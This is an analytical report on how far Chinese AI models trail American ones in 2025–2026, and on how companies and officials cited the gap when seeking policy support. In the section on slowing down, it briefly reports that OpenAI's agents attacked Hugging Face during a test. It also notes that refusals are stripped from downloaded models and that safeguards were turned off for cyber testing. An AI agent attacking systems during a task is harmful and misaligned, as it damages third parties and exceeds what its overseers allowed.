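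In the joint test, K3 clearly ranks above GLM-5.2 and well below the leading American models, but the test does not measure the lag in months. K3's overall cyber score is less certain than the other models' because it is based only on the 41 browser flaws. The score is also not a general measure of K3, because a model can be weak at hacking and strong at other work.

Evidence on GLM-5.3 is also mostly about hacking. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai delayed releasing the model's weights for two weeks because it thought the model was so capable of finding and exploiting security flaws. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment, though the scenarios were not identical. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks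 in controlled tests, researchers say*, the US standards institute that houses CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems. The newspaper gave that figure in a sentence about cyber security, so it probably applies only to that field.

These tests involved three Chinese companies. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking was the best Chinese model when it came out in November 2025, and CAISI (2025) saw it as a sign of growing depth in China's AI sector. Within nine months, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot again took the lead in turn. An estimate of the national lag based on one company's model can therefore go out of date within weeks.

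### Why other estimates differ

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, combines many benchmarks into a single index. It found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In a later analysis, it found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed models since January 2026.

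The seven-month and four-month figures measure different gaps. The first covers Chinese models of all kinds over about three years, and the second covers open-weight models from any country over a few months. The best open-weight models of 2026 were mostly Chinese, so the Chinese gap probably did shrink, but the difference between these two averages doesn't measure by how much.

Even a single model's score can give more than one estimate of the lag. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. That was slightly above the American model GPT-5, which scored 150.0 in August 2025, and slightly below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 that November. The lag is eight months if counted from GPT-5 and five if counted from Gemini 3 Pro. The margin of error on K2.6's score also included the score of GPT-5.5, which came out three days later.

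AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. The gap had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The two ends of the newer range come from different kinds of test. On 70 short tasks that each needed a specific skill, GLM-5.2 performed like Opus 4.6 and was 4.3 months behind. On long simulated attacks, it performed like Opus 4.5, which was about seven months old. Chinese models may therefore be further behind on work that takes many steps, which companies increasingly want models to do.

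Estimates for GLM-5.3 disagree even within the cyber field. The official figure is about four months behind, but Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag at six to seven months, based on an Epoch AI index of cyber tests. Counting back from August, a four-month lag would mean that GLM-5.3 matches American models from April, such as GPT-5.5, while a lag of six to seven months would mean that it matches those from January and February, such as Opus 4.6. Anthropic's own test favours the shorter lag, with GLM-5.3 developing working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, Anthropic's restricted cyber model.

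| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | V4, five fields | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek's results, as CAISI read them | V4, tests DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, four fields | About 6 months, from release dates |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber only | About 4 months, from release dates |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
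| AISI | Open-weight models, cyber only | 4–7 months |
| The Straits Times, citing the US standards institute | GLM-5.3, probably cyber only | About 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, cyber only | 6–7 months |

The 2.7% gap in Stanford's 2026 AI Index does not belong in this table because it is a percentage of a rating, not a length of time. Arena derives the rating from users' votes, and its zero point is arbitrary, so adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the percentage without any change in the models. If the leading model had a rating of about 1,500, a 2.7% gap would be about 40 points, which on the usual scale for such ratings means that users preferred its answer about 56% of the time. That difference is small, but most users ask fairly ordinary questions that several models can answer well.

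Arena also contributed to the most dramatic claims about K3. The day after the model's release, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's test of front-end coding, the part of programming that deals with what users see. In Arena's wider ranking of text answers, K3 finished ahead of Opus 4.8. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026), in the South China Morning Post, said that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". The article discloses that the newspaper is owned by Alibaba, which had just announced one of the two models Chow was describing.

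Those reports were accurate about Arena, but they generalized from users' votes in the week of a release. A week later, the joint British and American test found K3 far behind on hacking. Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world in July but ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). K3 fell in the ranking because American companies had released newer models.

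The lag is usually shortest on the day a Chinese company releases a new model. Suppose that China's best model is replaced every six months, and that each new one matches an American model that is four months old. The lag then grows from four months on release day to ten months just before the next release, and averages seven months. People who quote the release-day lag can therefore differ by three months from people who quote the average, even though both are correct.

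Estimates were diverging again in late November 2026. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, reported that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. That figure is an upper limit and partly a forecast, so it does not contradict the shorter lags that the testers measured over the summer. The tests since May support an overall lag of roughly four to eight months. They give little support to a lag of weeks, except on some work, such as front-end coding and competition mathematics.

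### Models that companies hold back

CAISI's comparison in May included only publicly released models. Companies have models before they release them, and the length of that delay affects the measured lag. If an American company tests a model internally for three months before releasing it, and a Chinese company releases an equal one five months after that release, the lag is five months by release date but eight months from when the American model was ready. Z.ai's two-week delay has the opposite effect, making the lag two weeks longer if it is counted to the release of GLM-5.3's weights rather than to the model's announcement.

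Anthropic restricted access to Mythos because of the risk of misuse, but CAISI included a preview version in its July report. The preview scored 57% on the test of browser flaws, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for GLM-5.2. Leaving Mythos out would make the American lead in hacking look much smaller.

Whether to include such a model depends on what the estimate is for. An estimate of what the United States could do in a conflict with China should count it, but it is irrelevant to a business choosing between products it can buy. The gap may be smaller still for a criminal, because anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can remove its refusals, while the American models available to the public have safeguards that CAISI turned off for its tests.

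Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, and outsiders know little about them. These companies have published the weights of many of their best systems, which suggests that they hold back less than American companies do. They could start to hold back more as their models become more dangerous or more profitable, and estimates based on downloadable models would then start to overstate how far behind China is.

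### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This can be much cheaper than discovering the same methods independently. On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of using distillation to extract capabilities from advanced American models. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's "apparent progress" depended on such extraction. The committee also made policy requests in the report, including support for an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models.

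Distillation does not make the result of a sound test wrong. A model that can break into a network is just as dangerous if it learned to do so from the outputs of American models. The word "apparent" is therefore misleading when applied to what Chinese models can do now. It makes more sense if the question is what Chinese companies could have built on their own, but the frontier lag was not designed to measure that.

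Distillation can still make some tests misleading. A model trained on another's answers is likely to do best on the kinds of question its developer asked the other model, and those may resemble popular benchmarks. It will probably do worse on topics where the American model refused to answer. The Decoder interpreted K3's weak hacking results this way, and noted that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's work. This is plausible, but Moonshot might also have spent less effort on training K3 to hack, and the test results fit either explanation. GLM-5.3's stronger results suggest that a Chinese company can narrow the gap in hacking, whatever methods it used.

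The House committee's finding covers both capabilities that Chinese developers extracted from American models and data that American firms helped to supply. Better defences against mass questioning would address only the extraction, since they would not stop a company from selling training data. The committee also wrote "much" instead of giving a number. Finding one would require comparing a Chinese model with a version trained without American outputs. Only the developers could easily do that, and they have no reason to publish the result.

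Distillation matters most when someone uses the current lag to predict the future. A developer that relies on it needs access to an American model before it can copy that model's answers, so it will tend to stay some months behind and find it hard to overtake. If Chinese developers do rely on distillation, it would be a mistake to extend the recent trend until China passes the United States. A prediction that China will fall far behind once American companies block distillation is just as unreliable, because nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much they depend on it. If Ahmed's figure of nine months turns out to be right, it will look like evidence that the defences worked, but export controls on chips could have slowed the same companies over the same period.

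## What companies and officials said about Chinese AI when seeking support, 2025–2026

By mid-2026, Chinese models were roughly four to eight months behind American ones in tests. Companies and officials seeking US government support had described the gap as narrowing, six to nine months, or "nanoseconds". Some wanted public money, but more wanted rule changes, such as fewer state laws on AI, a favourable reading of copyright law, or different limits on selling chips to China. Strictly, only the requests for money are funding claims, although a rule change can be worth more to a company than a grant.

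### OpenAI's two letters

On 13 March 2025, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, responded to a White House request for advice on its planned AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025) wrote that America was ahead but that "our lead is not wide and is narrowing". His evidence was DeepSeek's R1, released two months earlier, whose reasoning he rated "at best on par with several US models". That was a fair description of R1, but one model can only show that a lead is small. Lehane gave no earlier comparison, which he needed to show that the lead was narrowing.

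Lehane called DeepSeek, the company behind R1, "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled" without offering evidence, although its known funding came from a hedge fund. OpenAI had a commercial reason to want officials to believe this. Lehane also suggested requiring data centres in friendly countries to avoid Chinese models that violate privacy or create security risks, which would have kept out a cheap competitor.

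Lehane's strongest claim concerned copyright. AI companies train their models on large amounts of copyrighted text and argue that the American doctrine of fair use permits this. Lehane wrote that if Chinese developers had unrestricted data and American companies lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". OpenAI was then defending itself against newspapers and authors who had sued it over its training data. The claim inflated the threat in support of a legal rule, because R1 showed only that a Chinese company could come close to American companies while they were still training on such text, not what would happen if they had to stop. Lehane also argued that state AI laws gave Chinese companies an advantage, and asked for federal protection from them when state legislators had proposed 781 AI bills.

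Lehane wrote to the White House again on 27 October 2025. He stated that the United States "currently leads the world in developing artificial intelligence" and did not repeat the claim that the lead was narrowing (Lehane, 2025). Instead, he warned about electricity. China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States had added 51. He called the difference the "electron gap" and proposed a national target of adding 100 gigawatts a year.

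China did add far more power capacity than the United States, but Lehane's figures are easy to misread. He wrote that China accounted for more than half of the world's growth and that the United States "contributed just 51 GW, or 12%". The 12% is the American addition as a share of China's, although his wording suggests a share of world growth. Capacity also isn't the same as output, and most of China's new capacity was solar, which produces nothing at night. Chinese homes and factories will use most of the power, so the figure is only a very indirect measure of AI capability.

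OpenAI needed electricity regardless of what China built. It had announced data centres with nearly 7 gigawatts of planned capacity and more than $400 billion of investment over three years. Lehane asked, among other things, for a manufacturing tax credit to cover AI servers and data centres, which would have lowered the cost of such projects.

### Anthropic and chip controls

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded to DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 with *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He accepted that DeepSeek had come close to American models "at least in some respects". He thought many claims about its threat to American leadership were "greatly overstated", but concluded that limits on chip exports had become even more important.

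Anthropic (2025) sent its advice on the Action Plan a week before OpenAI did. It asked the government to "widen the U.S. AI lead" without saying in that passage how wide the lead was. It wanted controls on the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for sale to China, and a closer look at a rule that let buyers in many countries order up to 1,700 advanced chips, worth about $40 million, without review. It also claimed that existing controls had "effectively constrained" rival states from making significant advances, which is hard to reconcile with the release of R1 less than two months earlier.

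Between them, the January essay and the March submission treated weak Chinese models as evidence that the controls were working and strong ones as evidence that the controls needed to be tighter. Either inference may be sound, but together they meant that no test of Chinese models could count against the request. The argument depends on whether a shortage of chips is holding China back. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, made that claim to the Senate in December 2025, testifying that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap (Chhabra, 2025).

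In May 2026, Anthropic's *2028* cited an analysis that projected Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The company estimated that American models were "at least several months ahead" but acknowledged that such estimates were uncertain. It argued that tighter controls and action against distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

At the Aspen Security Forum on 15 July 2026, Chhabra gave a more exact figure, putting the average American lead at six to nine months (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Anthropic was then calling for tighter export controls. Chhabra's estimate agrees fairly well with CAISI's results, though it is towards the long end of what the tests support.

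Chhabra also said that America could have been "a year to 18 months ahead" if Chinese companies had not distilled its models. Only those companies could check this estimate. His statement that Anthropic was closing millions of accounts a week suggests that distillation was widespread, but it does not show how many months of progress the Chinese companies gained.

Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and buys large numbers of chips, so a rule that kept chips out of China could help it both as a competitor and as a buyer. In January 2026 Amodei said the company had "almost never lost a deal" to Chinese rivals, according to TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026), which suggests that competition for business customers was not yet a pressing worry. Anthropic had also given up some possible revenue by refusing to sell to companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever those companies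 were located. According to the same summary, Amodei claimed a lead of "many years". He was arguing against chip sales, so he probably meant a lead in chipmaking, where the claim is much easier to support than it is for models.

### Nvidia's "nanoseconds"

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, also said that China was close behind, but he wanted to sell it chips. At a conference in Washington, he called China "not behind" and then "right behind" (Cove, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China is ‘right behind’ in AI*). In a later podcast he said China was "nanoseconds behind" and, PC Gamer reported, tied this to the need for American companies to "go compete" there.

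On 5 November 2025, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Financial Times that "China is going to win the AI race", according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025). He complained that American states could produce "50 new regulations" while Beijing subsidized energy for companies that used Chinese chips. In a statement later that day, he again said China was nanoseconds behind. Combs (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang issues China warning after victory lap in Washington*, noted that Huang had just failed to persuade the Trump administration to let him sell Nvidia's powerful Blackwell chips to China.

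Huang can't have meant "nanosecond" literally, but even as a figure of speech it does not fit the tests, since Epoch AI never put the gap below four months. The evidence he offered in November was about energy and regulation, neither of which measures how good a country's models are. His forecast that China would win was threat inflation, although he withdrew it within hours.

Huang had a more serious argument about software. Developers write programs for the chips they can get. If China's many developers use Nvidia's chips, their work makes those chips more useful everywhere, but if they have to use Huawei's, Huawei gains customers, experience and money to improve. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says China is Going to Win AI Race* reported his view that America could win if the world, including China, ran on Nvidia systems. In an interview reported by Ma (2025), he also warned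 that policies that hurt China could hurt the United States more.

Anthropic replies that Beijing started its big chip programmes years before the export controls and still hasn't caught up, so selling chips would give China something it can't make and wouldn't slow its efforts to make it. Later events complicated both positions. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reported in September 2026 that Trump was open to selling China Nvidia's H200, but that Beijing had avoided the chip to develop its own industry. Permission to sell may not be enough to keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's systems. A Chinese government desperate for chips would probably also have taken them, although Chinese AI companies may want them more than their government does.

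In December Huang told an audience that Nvidia was "generations ahead" of China in AI chips, Fortune (2025) reported. That can be true even if Chinese models are close behind. Nvidia's investors would also want to hear it, while the warnings about the AI race were more useful for persuading officials.

### Kratsios's testimony

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, testified to a House subcommittee on 14 January 2026. In his written statement, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (Kratsios, 2026), he said that America had "held a comfortable lead in AI" in 2020 but that "by 2024 the gap had begun to close significantly". He cited no evidence and referred to "our closest competitors" without naming China.

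Kratsios's claim that the gap narrowed is plausible, since R1 came out just after the period he described. His claim of a comfortable lead in 2020 is more doubtful as an account of what people thought at the time, since in 2021 the NSCAI's leaders called China "an AI peer in many areas". The NSCAI's leaders were asking for money, and Kratsios was comparing a year when he was Trump's chief technology officer with the last full year of the Biden administration. His next sentences credited Trump with restoring American confidence. He had also been a managing director of Scale AI, a data company, between his two periods in government (Hendrix, 2025).

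Kratsios asked Congress for "regulatory clarity and certainty", which in practice meant a national framework that would override many state AI laws. Bloomberg Government's *AI Framework Should Be Priority for Congress, Trump Adviser Says* (2026) reported it that way. *Trump adviser warns China closing AI gap, presses Congress for action*, an Indian news agency report carried by Siasat, gave a different impression. It described Kratsios as warning of China's rapid progress and urging Congress to act on "legislation, funding and infrastructure".

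He discussed funding only when a congressman asked which parts of the plan would most strengthen the country. According to Lima-Strong (2026), in *Transcript*, he said that the government had to keep investing in AI research and that the administration had held its proposed AI funding steady while cutting elsewhere. He was defending the existing level of funding and gave no sum.

The administration had also proposed a 28% cut for fiscal year 2026 to the budget of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, the body that measures Chinese AI. McKenzie (2026), in *Kratsios Calls on Congress to Back Federal AI Strategy*, reported that Congress was instead about to keep the budget roughly level. The proposal did not necessarily reduce CAISI's own share, but it seems inconsistent with a warning that the gap with China was closing.

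### Requests for money and requests for rules

| Speaker | Public money | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2025 | Federal purchases and guarantees for computing, loans, tax credits, security projects | Protection from state laws, fair use, updated export controls |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Wider tax credits, grants, loan guarantees, a reserve of raw materials | Faster permits and grid connections |
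| Anthropic, March 2025 | More money for export enforcement, AI purchases in the president's budget | Tighter chip controls, faster permits for power |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | None reported | Tighter chip controls |
| Nvidia, 2025 | None reported | Chip sales to China, fewer state laws |
| Kratsios, January 2026 | Steady AI research budgets | A national framework for AI |

OpenAI made the broadest funding requests. In October it tied them directly to China, arguing that grants and loans would counter Chinese distortion of the markets for copper, rare earths and other materials. It also proposed a "Classified Stargate", a set of secure data centres for government AI that would combine private capital with government partners. Neither letter gave a dollar figure for the public money. Anthropic asked for more enforcement money, also without naming a sum, so Congress would have had to estimate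 the cost of all these requests itself. Some of that cost would never have appeared in an appropriations bill, since a tax credit reduces revenue and a loan guarantee costs money mainly if the borrower defaults.

The requests for rules had mixed results. Congress twice removed provisions blocking state AI laws from larger bills, and in December 2025 Trump signed an order threatening states with lawsuits and the loss of broadband money. Anthropic said many recommendations in the finished Action Plan reflected its advice, but its *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* still asked for strict export controls. By September 2026 Trump was keeping controls on the most advanced chips but was willing to allow sales of the H200, which gave Anthropic and Nvidia each part of what they wanted.

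### The call to slow down

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. He was worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test that summer. He proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside each company, coordination between companies in democracies, and eventually coordination with authoritarian governments.

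Amodei did not want China to use a slowdown in AI development to catch up. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres. He also wanted action against distillation and urged democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible".

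These conditions matter because a lead limits how long one side can slow down alone. Suppose America is eight months ahead and halves its pace while China continues at America's old pace. China catches up after 16 months, during which American companies make eight months' worth of progress. They gain eight extra months for safety work, equal to the original lead, and a gentler slowdown would produce the same total over a longer period. Amodei hoped for "even an extra year or two", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. A lead of six to nine months is not enough for that unless China also slows down, but the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic had described in May would be.

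China might also slow down without agreeing to, if its companies depend heavily on distillation. The lead would then last longer than this calculation suggests.

Trump rejected the AI slowdown proposal, saying that the United States was ahead of China and needed to stay there, and that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). Leavy (2026) agreed with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The argument was already common in Congress. At a Senate hearing in June, Senator Jim Banks said that no contest mattered more to America's future than beating China in AI (Quaggin, 2026, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*).

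Trump and Amodei both said that America led in AI and should keep leading. But a lead can be a reason to think there is time for safety work or a reason to refuse any delay, and choosing between them requires an estimate of how large the lead is. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thought China was too far behind for a slowdown to end the West's dominance. He pointed to the strength of OpenAI and Anthropic, which shows that other American companies are also behind, but not how many months China would need to catch up.

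In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) questioned the goal. He agreed that America could not simply stop while China continued, but found the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asked how a small advantage in models would become military domination, and why energy, manufacturing and alliances should matter so little. China's commerce ministry dismissed Amodei's essay as Cold War thinking, and the state-run Global Times called it an attempt to curb China's AI development. China has an obvious interest in opposing chip controls, but Amodei had asked for measures that would hold it back.

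### Whether interest drove the estimates

If the speakers had fitted their estimates to their requests, the estimates should have changed when the requests did, as OpenAI's did. In March 2025, Lehane wanted relief from laws that affect how companies make models, and he wrote that the US lead in models was narrowing. In October he mainly wanted power stations and factories, and he wrote that the US led in models but trailed in electricity. The two letters do not contradict each other, and he mainly changed which measure he used. OpenAI released GPT-5 between the two letters, so he may simply have changed his mind about the lead in models.

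For most of 2025, Huang described China as "very close" or "nanoseconds" behind, whether he was discussing chip sales or state laws. This consistency is weak evidence that his estimates were independent of his requests, because all of the requests would have helped Nvidia.

Anthropic's record is better evidence that interest did not determine the estimate. In July 2026, Chhabra gave a much longer gap than the two months CAISI had found in DeepSeek's own test results, although the shorter figure would have caused more alarm. The longer gap still partly served Anthropic's interest, because it suggests that export controls work. In September the company also called for a slowdown. A very large lead would have made that easier to defend, but Amodei treated the lead as a limit on how much democracies could slow down. Critics suspected him of marketing before Anthropic's planned share offering,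 but that does not explain why he would draw attention to a weakness in his own proposal.

A company's claims can also be accurate when it benefits from them. Anthropic stood to gain from tighter controls, but Chhabra's estimate of the lead agreed with government tests that Anthropic did not run. OpenAI needed electricity, and it was right that China had added far more capacity. Both companies know things about frontier models that outsiders don't, so ignoring them would make estimates worse.

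Anthropic and Nvidia both told the government that China was close behind, but Anthropic wanted to withhold chips from China and Nvidia wanted to sell them. Even a perfect measurement of the lag would not settle which policy is better, because that depends on how much faster Chinese developers would improve with Nvidia's chips and how much faster Huawei would improve without Nvidia as a competitor.

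## American AI as the argument for spending in China and Europe

Chinese and European officials point to American AI for much the same purposes as Americans point to Chinese AI. China and Europe usually trail the United States, which makes their estimates easier to check. The CIA had to guess what Soviet institutes were building, but people in Beijing and Brussels can read American research and test many American products. But a government that trails can still choose to cite the measure on which it looks weakest.

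### How AlphaGo entered the case for China's plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at Go, a board game that originated in China. Sixteen months later the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

The best-known link between AlphaGo's success and China's AI plan rests on little testimony. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding 2018), an Oxford University study, repeats a New York Times report that two professors who advised on the plan called AlphaGo's success a "Sputnik moment". Quartz noted that the newspaper had not named them. Later accounts sound more certain. Harvard's Belfer Center traced the plan to President Xi Jinping's personal reaction, citing a book by Kai-Fu Lee, who invests in Chinese AI companies. But Lee applied the phrase to a different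 match, which AlphaGo played against the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017. That match came too late to start the planning, because in February the government had already added AI to its national "megaprojects", which bring substantial research money.

*Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016) is better evidence, because Pan was making the case for a programme at the time. The paper cited AlphaGo's victory and a count of about 140 AI start-ups that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies had bought since 2011, and it urged China to "plan and implement strategies as soon as possible". The Chinese Academy of Engineering proposed the megaproject under the same name, "Artificial Intelligence 2.0".

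Foreign progress was only part of Pan's argument. He wrote more about what AI could do for Chinese cities, factories, hospitals and pollution control, and he thought machines were unlikely to surpass general human intelligence within 60 years. He also used Japan's Fifth Generation project as a warning, writing that it had spent $850 million without a breakthrough. That is about twice the figure in Ishikawa's retrospective.

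AlphaGo probably raised the priority of a policy that Chinese ministries were already developing. Ding lists several earlier steps, including the "Internet Plus" initiative of 2015 and a three-year AI plan for 2016 to 2018.

### The American reports of 2016

The Obama administration published three reports on AI, starting in October 2016. Elsa Kania, an analyst who helped translate China's AI plan, said in the 2018 New York Times article *As China Marches Forward on A.I., the White House Is Silent* that the American reports were "seemingly the impetus" for China's strategy. Both governments wanted more long-term research money, more trained researchers, and more data sharing by companies.

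Chinese officials could have read the American reports. A Beijing Normal University website carries a Chinese translation of the first, the National Science and Technology Council's *为人工智能的未来做好准备* (2016), or "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence". Ding found that searches for AI on Baidu, China's main search engine, jumped when that report came out. But he warned of "mirror-imaging", the mistake of assuming that others interpret events as we would. The resemblance between the documents is fairly weak evidence, since almost any national AI strategy includes proposals for research, training and data.

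American advocates soon used the Chinese plan to argue for more funding at home. In the same New York Times article, Jack Clark, who then ran policy at OpenAI, complained that the American government was not giving AI "full-throated support, including financial support". An article for the Council on Foreign Relations described AlphaGo as China's Sputnik moment and argued that the United States needed its own "surge of focus and funding". Advocates in each country were responding partly to the other's policy documents, which are better evidence of a government's goals than of its engineers' abilities.

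### What the plan said about China's position

The State Council wrote that there was "still a gap between China's overall level of development of AI" and that of developed countries, according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). It said China lacked major original results in basic theory and core algorithms, lacked high-end chips and key equipment, and had far too few leading researchers. The section that makes this case does not name AlphaGo or the United States.

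In the same section, the State Council also boasted that China was "leading the world in voice recognition and visual recognition technologies" and ranked second in the world for papers and patents. The Obama reports had already put China ahead of the United States in papers on deep learning, the method behind most recent progress in AI. The two rankings can both be right if they cover different fields, but it is odd that each government used a count that put its own country behind another.

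The plan describes both weaknesses and strengths, which suits a request for support. The most persuasive position is to be behind but able to catch up, because a country that claims to be far ahead appears to need little money and one that seems hopelessly behind is a poor investment.

Most of the weaknesses the State Council admitted were real. The shortage of advanced chips was still holding Chinese developers back nine years later, so the State Council had not invented it to justify spending. Its claim of a lead in voice and visual recognition is harder to judge because it cited no test.

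### Who gained from the 2017 plan

The plan set targets for AI industry output, starting with 150 billion yuan in 2020. Ding calculated that this was ten times one research firm's estimate for 2017. The targets did not cover public spending, and the plan's section on resources gives no total budget. The State Council told officials to make full use of existing money and to draw in private capital. The clearest new research money was for the megaproject, for which IDA's analysts later identified $82 million in 2018.

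Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), in *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI*, described China's Ministry of Science and Technology as "waning" and argued that it and related agencies had driven the plan to stay relevant. The plan tied AI to almost every major science programme and created a new office inside the ministry. An earlier AI plan had shared responsibility among four agencies. The industry ministry issued its own AI action plan that December, and 15 offices were eventually involved. American AI was therefore useful in a contest between Chinese ministries, much as Soviet missiles had helped the US Air Force compete with the Army and Navy.

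Two days after the plan appeared, Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017) quoted Wang Zhigang, a vice-minister in that ministry, calling the plan a major step towards making China a global leader in science and technology. He was describing an ambition, which did not contradict the plan's public account of China's weaknesses. But the news report led with that ambition, while the weaknesses were in the document that other officials would use to seek money.

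### Chinese descriptions of the gap in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 Xi told the Communist Party's Politburo that China had to recognize its gaps in AI and redouble its efforts. He promised support through government purchasing, research and training. China had launched its 60 billion yuan national AI fund earlier that year, so he may have been explaining an existing policy rather than winning new money for it.

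At a Beijing summit in January 2026, Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), said of Chinese and American AI that "the truth may be that the gap is actually widening", according to Mint's *Chinese AI developers say they can’t beat America without better chips*. At the same summit, Justin Lin, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at 20% or less. He said American companies could devote huge amounts of computing power to new research, while his team was "stretched thin" serving customers.

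Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, was less pessimistic than some others at the summit. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reported that he thought China could realistically catch up in three to five years. He saw the lack of advanced chipmaking machines as the main technical obstacle.

Tang's pessimism is more credible because a founder thinking only of the share price would have claimed that the gap was closing. Zhipu's shares had begun trading the week of the summit, which it co-organized with Tsinghua University, according to Business Today's *'Stretched thin'* (2026). Zhipu and another start-up, MiniMax, had together raised more than $1 billion.

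Tang could have had other reasons to stress the gap. Inc. Russia, retelling a South China Morning Post report, wrote that he hoped young researchers would make breakthroughs if the state kept improving conditions for innovation. It added that Beijing might be holding up orders for Nvidia's H200 chips. Executives who wanted the chips would have had good reason to tell their government how badly they needed computing power. However, none of the executives in these reports asks for a specific sum or names a state fund.

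Tests of released models do not support Tang's suggestion that the gap might be widening. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the lag of open-weight models on cyber tasks shrank between 2025 and 2026. But Tang argued that popular open-weight models gave a misleading picture because American companies had strong unreleased models, which those tests could not cover.

DeepSeek seemed to describe a shorter lag behind American AI for its own model than for China's AI industry. CAISI read the results DeepSeek published with its V4 model in April 2026 as implying a lag of about two months. *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) reports that in July DeepSeek's founder said the country's AI industry trailed by six to 18 months. Liang blamed a shortage of computing power rather than of talent. The upper end of his range is more than twice as long as most of the tests suggest.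 A company can use a short lag to sell a model and a long one to argue for more chips. But the two figures may be consistent, because Liang may have been thinking of research and infrastructure as well as finished models.

*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in China Daily, an English-language newspaper that the Chinese state runs largely for foreign readers, put the performance gap at about 3%, the lowest on record. Like the 2.7% gap in Stanford's index, this percentage means little without the scale used to measure it. *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued* (Shen, 2026) reported that China was ahead in the use of AI in everyday products, but a country can lead in this while its best models trail.

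### One year, two very different gaps

Estimates of the gap with American AI can range from a few months to several years, depending on the measure. In January 2026 Mint cited an estimate by the bank UBS that capital spending by China's leading internet companies was about $57 billion in 2025, roughly a tenth of that by their American peers.

To compare that ratio with a frontier lag, one can estimate how long the American companies would have taken to grow from the Chinese level of spending to their own. Capital Group's figures imply that American spending was rising by 86% a year between 2025 and 2026, a rate at which it would grow tenfold in about 3.7 years. Growth was almost certainly slower in earlier years, so the actual time was probably longer. Capital Group's totals for 2025 give a smaller ratio, about 7.5 to 1, which still implies more than three years at the same growth rate.

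The Chinese companies were at least three years behind in capital spending, while tests of their models in 2026 suggested a lag of roughly four to eight months. These figures can both be right because much of the American money bought data centres to serve customers, and some had nothing to do with AI. Chinese developers could also learn from published research, train on the outputs of American models, and rent Nvidia's chips in Southeast Asia or the Middle East.

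Officials can truthfully quote the three-year figure when asking for data centre funding or the figure in months when reassuring the public. Deciding whether more spending is worthwhile also requires knowing how much the shortage of computing power limits the models.

An index that combines several measures still requires a choice about how much weight to give each one. In 2018 Ding scored countries on chips, data, research and commercial activity, and gave China 17 points out of 100 and the United States 33. China led only on data. He calculated that data would have to matter more than four times as much as each of the other factors for the two countries to score equally. Someone who believed that data was decisive could therefore have drawn a much more alarming conclusion from the same numbers.

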